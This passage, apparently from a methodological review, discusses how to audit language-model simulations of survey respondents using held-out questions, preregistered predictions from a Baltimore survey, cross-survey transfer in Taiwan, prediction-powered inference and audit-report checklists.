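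Hullman and colleagues describe a way to make the assumption true by design. The researcher lists every question of interest, then picks some at random for real people to answer. The result applies only to questions on the list. With a list of 300 questions, for example, a random 60 would give a fair estimate of the model's accuracy on the other 240, even if the model had memorized some of them. If the same people answer all 60, the auditor can also score 1,770 pairs of questions.

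### Holding out questions, groups and countries

Most surveys were not planned this way, so auditors usually have to hold out part of an existing one. They keep some questions, groups or countries out of the prompts, the training and the choice of settings, then score the joint structure on those held-out parts. The FR-LLM method, for example, kept its advantage in Cronbach's alpha on questions and countries left out of its training.

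A held-out result shows less when the remaining questions are similar to the ones held out. If a scale has ten similar items and the auditor holds out two at random, the other eight provide a lot of information about the answers to those two. Holding out every question on a topic is a harder test and closer to the situation of someone asking a new question.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) found in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* that accuracy on some questions may not carry over to others, even on the same subject. They gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 Eurobarometer survey on artificial intelligence. Several models preserved much of the real ordering of age and education groups on broad attitudes to AI, but attitudes to specific uses of AI at work were much harder to reproduce. An auditor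 who had tested only the broad questions would have been too optimistic about the specific ones, although the respondents and the survey were the same.

Results may not carry over between models either. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran eleven tests on nine language models, using twenty sources of human data. Richer profiles improved predictions for some models and worsened them for others, so a profile format that passes with one model needs to be tested again with another.

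Any held-out test also needs a baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) builds one for questions from the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. It uses real answers set aside for the purpose to predict each answer from demographics, then scores every language model against those predictions.

### Results the model may have memorized

A question that the auditor held out may still be in the model's training data. Some researchers check by asking the model. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, researchers asked three models ten times per question for the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey, and every reply was that the model did not recall them.

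Such denials are weak evidence. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), three models likewise declined all 180 requests to recall published figures. When the researchers removed the option to decline, two models complied. The figures they gave as recalled were off by 7.1 and 7.3 points on average, slightly better than the 7.7 and 8.8 points for their ordinary estimates. This does not prove that the models had memorized the figures, since they could have been estimating in both cases, but it shows that a refusal is a poor guide to what a model can produce.

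These checks also cover only totals, and information about joint structure can leak in other ways. A model may have been trained on the person-level file, or on articles reporting which answers go together. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires and found that they could recall the items, use the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score. The scoring rules specify which items belong to the same scale, so a model that can use them could produce a convincing correlation matrix for a famous questionnaire even if it could not do so for a new one.

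### Predictions registered before the survey

A model cannot have memorized survey results if its predictions are recorded before anyone has answered. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, by Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, did this with the Baltimore Area Survey, a yearly survey of the city and the surrounding county. GPT-4.1 answered as each of the 1,271 participants in the 2025 survey, given that person's profile and answers to 258 questions. On July 8, 2026, before interviews for the next survey began, the researchers registered predictions for 22 questions introduced that year. A new sample of 1,161 residents then answered the questions.

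The aim was to help survey designers choose between draft questions, so the main test was whether the simulation ranked the questions correctly, for example by average answer. The table gives rank correlations with the real order, where 1 is a perfect match. One baseline uses the real answers to whichever 2025 question had the most similar wording. The last column compares two random halves of the 2026 respondents.

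| Questions ranked by | Simulation | Most similar 2025 question | Two halves of the real sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

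This is good evidence that a simulation can provide useful information about questions before anyone has answered them. The baseline is crude (it matched a question on cycling to one on religious attendance), but the simulation beat it by a wide margin on averages and on the city–county gap. The gaps are associations between profile and answer, so the study also tests part of the joint structure. With only 22 questions, the estimates are imprecise, and the 95% interval for the 0.71 runs from 0.34 to 0.90.

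The simulation was much worse at predicting amounts. Its distribution of answers differed significantly from the real one on 20 of the 22 questions. For example, 85% of simulated residents walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones. The simulation also predicted the direction of the gaps better than their size. When the researchers ranked questions by the size of the gap regardless of direction, the correlation fell to 0.48 for city and county, −0.05 for race and 0.07 for employment.

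The study did not test correlations between answers, though it easily could. The 22 questions make 231 pairs, and the model answered all the new questions for a person in one call. The registration fixed the simulated answers themselves, so a later comparison of the correlation matrices would still use predictions made in advance.

Registration does not ensure that the questions are new. Ten of the 22 had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model might have seen older results. This does not seem to explain its success, because the correlation for average answers was 0.80 on the other twelve. Overlap with the prompt was a bigger problem. The researchers had set aside six further questions that resembled ones from 2025 and turned out to be worded identically. Every simulated resident with a valid earlier answer repeated it. Including the six would have raised the correlation for averages from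 0.71 to 0.86. One repeated question remained among the 22, on whether people had opened their windows in the past day. The simulation copied the 2025 answers and predicted 64%, but the real figure was 37.5%. An auditor should therefore compare the wording of the target questions with everything in the profile before scoring.

Accuracy also varied by subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.05 for a group of questions mostly about local businesses and 0.17 for questions about the neighbourhood, such as how many neighbours people knew by name. Only 4% of the simulated residents said they knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% of real residents. An audit made up of opinion questions would not have revealed that the simulated residents knew too much.

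### From one set of answers to another

An auditor who cannot wait for a new survey can predict some of a person's answers from that person's other answers. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three open-weight models received each person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, then predicted the answers to 14 others. The table shows how often each method chose exactly the right option.

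| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Regression on demographics | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest trained on about 960 respondents | 58.3% |

Ku and colleagues note that the best language model, Qwen, reached about 90% of the random forest's accuracy without any training on this population. But giving everyone the most common answer reaches 80% of the random forest's accuracy. Improvement over that baseline is a better comparison. Qwen improved on it by 5.5 points and the random forest by 11.7, so Qwen achieved a little less than half of the random forest's gain.

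The average also hides a serious failure on one question, where people placed themselves on a scale from independence to unification with China, the main division in Taiwanese politics. The language models were right 23% of the time on average and the random forest 56%, although the prompts included the person's answers on national identity and on the pace of independence and unification. On which party would do most to improve welfare, the language models matched the random forest at about 67%. A researcher who audited only the welfare question would not have found the failure on the independence question.

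Despite the study's name, both sets of questions came from the same survey, and each target question had a related one in the prompt. The prompts also gave the population's answer distributions as a guide, and these would not exist for a question nobody had asked. The study is therefore a fairly easy test of transfer. It scored each answer separately, so it does not show whether the 14 predicted answers are related to one another as real people's answers are, but an auditor could use the same files to check all 91 pairs.

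### A small sample of real answers

The most direct reply to the objection is to ask a few real people the new questions, simulate those same people, and compare the two sets of answers.

Suppose 200 people answer two new yes/no questions, and 40% say yes to both. The simulation estimates 48%. It wrongly counts 19% of the people as saying yes to both and misses another 11% who did. The estimated error is 8 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 15.5 points, so the simulation's figure is probably too high, but the size of the error is unclear. The 200 real answers alone estimate the share to within 6.8 points either way, which is more precise than the estimate of the error.

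Combining the real and simulated answers gives a better estimate. Prediction-powered inference, the correction that Choi and colleagues applied with a pilot of 74 people, weights the simulated answers according to their accuracy on the linked sample. If the researcher can simulate many more people, the combined estimate is as precise as one from *n*/(1 − *r*²) real interviews, where *n* is the number of real people and *r* is the correlation between their real and simulated answers. Here *r* is 0.40, so with 200 interviews the combined estimate is as precise as one from 238. Matching the precision of 400 interviews would take a correlation of 0.71.

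Gains in practice have been about this size or smaller. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions on moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of 13%, and that the best gain in a study of two large social surveys was 14%. The correction is more useful for removing bias. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) cites results in which simulation alone left population estimates biased by 24% to 86%, and correction with a small human sample reduced the bias to below 5%.

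Much of the objection still holds after this reply, because the trustworthy part of the answer comes mostly from real people. Hullman and colleagues wonder whether a researcher who has collected enough answers to measure the model's bias would be just as satisfied with those answers alone. Small samples also limit what an auditor can check. By the rule of about 32 people per cell, 200 people are enough for a table of two yes/no questions but not for a table of three.

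### Matching the evidence to the use

Several of the 2026 papers on validation conclude that no simulation is valid in general. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues argue that a simulation's suitability depends on the model, the prompt and the intended analysis, and they refuse to combine their measures into one score. Chidichimo and colleagues also set no universal pass mark.

Kutzner and colleagues give the fullest account of what each use requires. For exploratory work, such as piloting a questionnaire, a simulation needs human-like averages, spread and reactions to wording in every relevant group. To replace a human sample in a comparison between groups, it must also reproduce the effects of known experiments and the relationships between answers, and it needs some real answers for calibration. To forecast behaviour, it must predict what people do, since a survey only records what they say. They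 count it as a failure if correlations between simulated answers are tidier than those between human answers, which fits the excess constraint other studies have found.

The Baltimore results suggest that the standard for exploratory work may be too strict. That simulation failed on the distribution of answers to nearly every question, yet it would have helped a survey designer decide which questions to test first. The stricter standard seems right for someone who wants to publish the percentages or study how the answers relate to each other.

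A passed audit is therefore weaker evidence the more the user's purpose differs from what the auditor tested. A new question on a subject the audit covered, with the same population, model and prompt, is a modest change. A new subject or country is a larger one, and the Taiwanese sovereignty question shows how badly a model can do even when it has related answers to work from.

### What an audit report should record

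Readers can judge that distance only if the auditor reports enough detail. Kutzner and colleagues propose a twelve-item checklist. The next table lists several of those items, along with others that matter for joint structure, and the middle column shows what the entries would be for the Baltimore study.

| Item | Baltimore study | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model and settings | GPT-4.1, version of April 14, 2025, temperature 0.3 | Whether the result applies to the model they plan to use |
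| Prompt and profiles | One call per person, with a profile and 258 earlier answers | Whether a shorter profile could be expected to work as well |
| Reference survey | 1,161 residents of one metropolitan area in 2026, with survey weights | Which population the result covers, and how precisely |
| Date of predictions | July 8, 2026, before interviewing | Whether the model could have memorized the results |
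| Overlap with earlier questions | Ten questions asked in 2024 and one in 2025 | How new the questions were |
| Baselines | Most similar earlier question, average for the subject, two halves of the real sample | Whether the model added anything, and how much room for improvement remained |
| Tolerances | Significance thresholds for rank correlations, none for correlations between answers | Which uses the pass covers |
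| Changes to the plan | Four, including the recovery of valid answers that faulty code had discarded | Whether the conclusions depend on later decisions |

The last item affected one of the study's conclusions. The researchers reported both versions of the analysis, and with the predictions exactly as registered, the correlation for the employment gap was 0.43 instead of 0.57 and missed the threshold.

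Auditors also need to commit to tolerances for joint structure in advance. An auditor might require that 90% of the correlations between answers fall within 0.10 of the human values. With 1,000 people in each file, two samples of real people would agree this closely on about 97% of weakly correlated pairs, so the requirement is fair. With 300 in each, they would agree on only about 78%, and the auditor would need a looser tolerance or a larger survey.

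The report should also give the results for each main group, with the worst result beside the average, and identify who ran and paid for the audit. Kutzner and colleagues include this disclosure in their checklist and make it themselves. Several of them work for Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulated audiences, which also funded the others' time.

A provider may update its model without notice, so a passed audit applies only to the version tested on that date. An auditor who keeps some reference answers unpublished can repeat the test on later versions, which will have had no chance to learn those answers.
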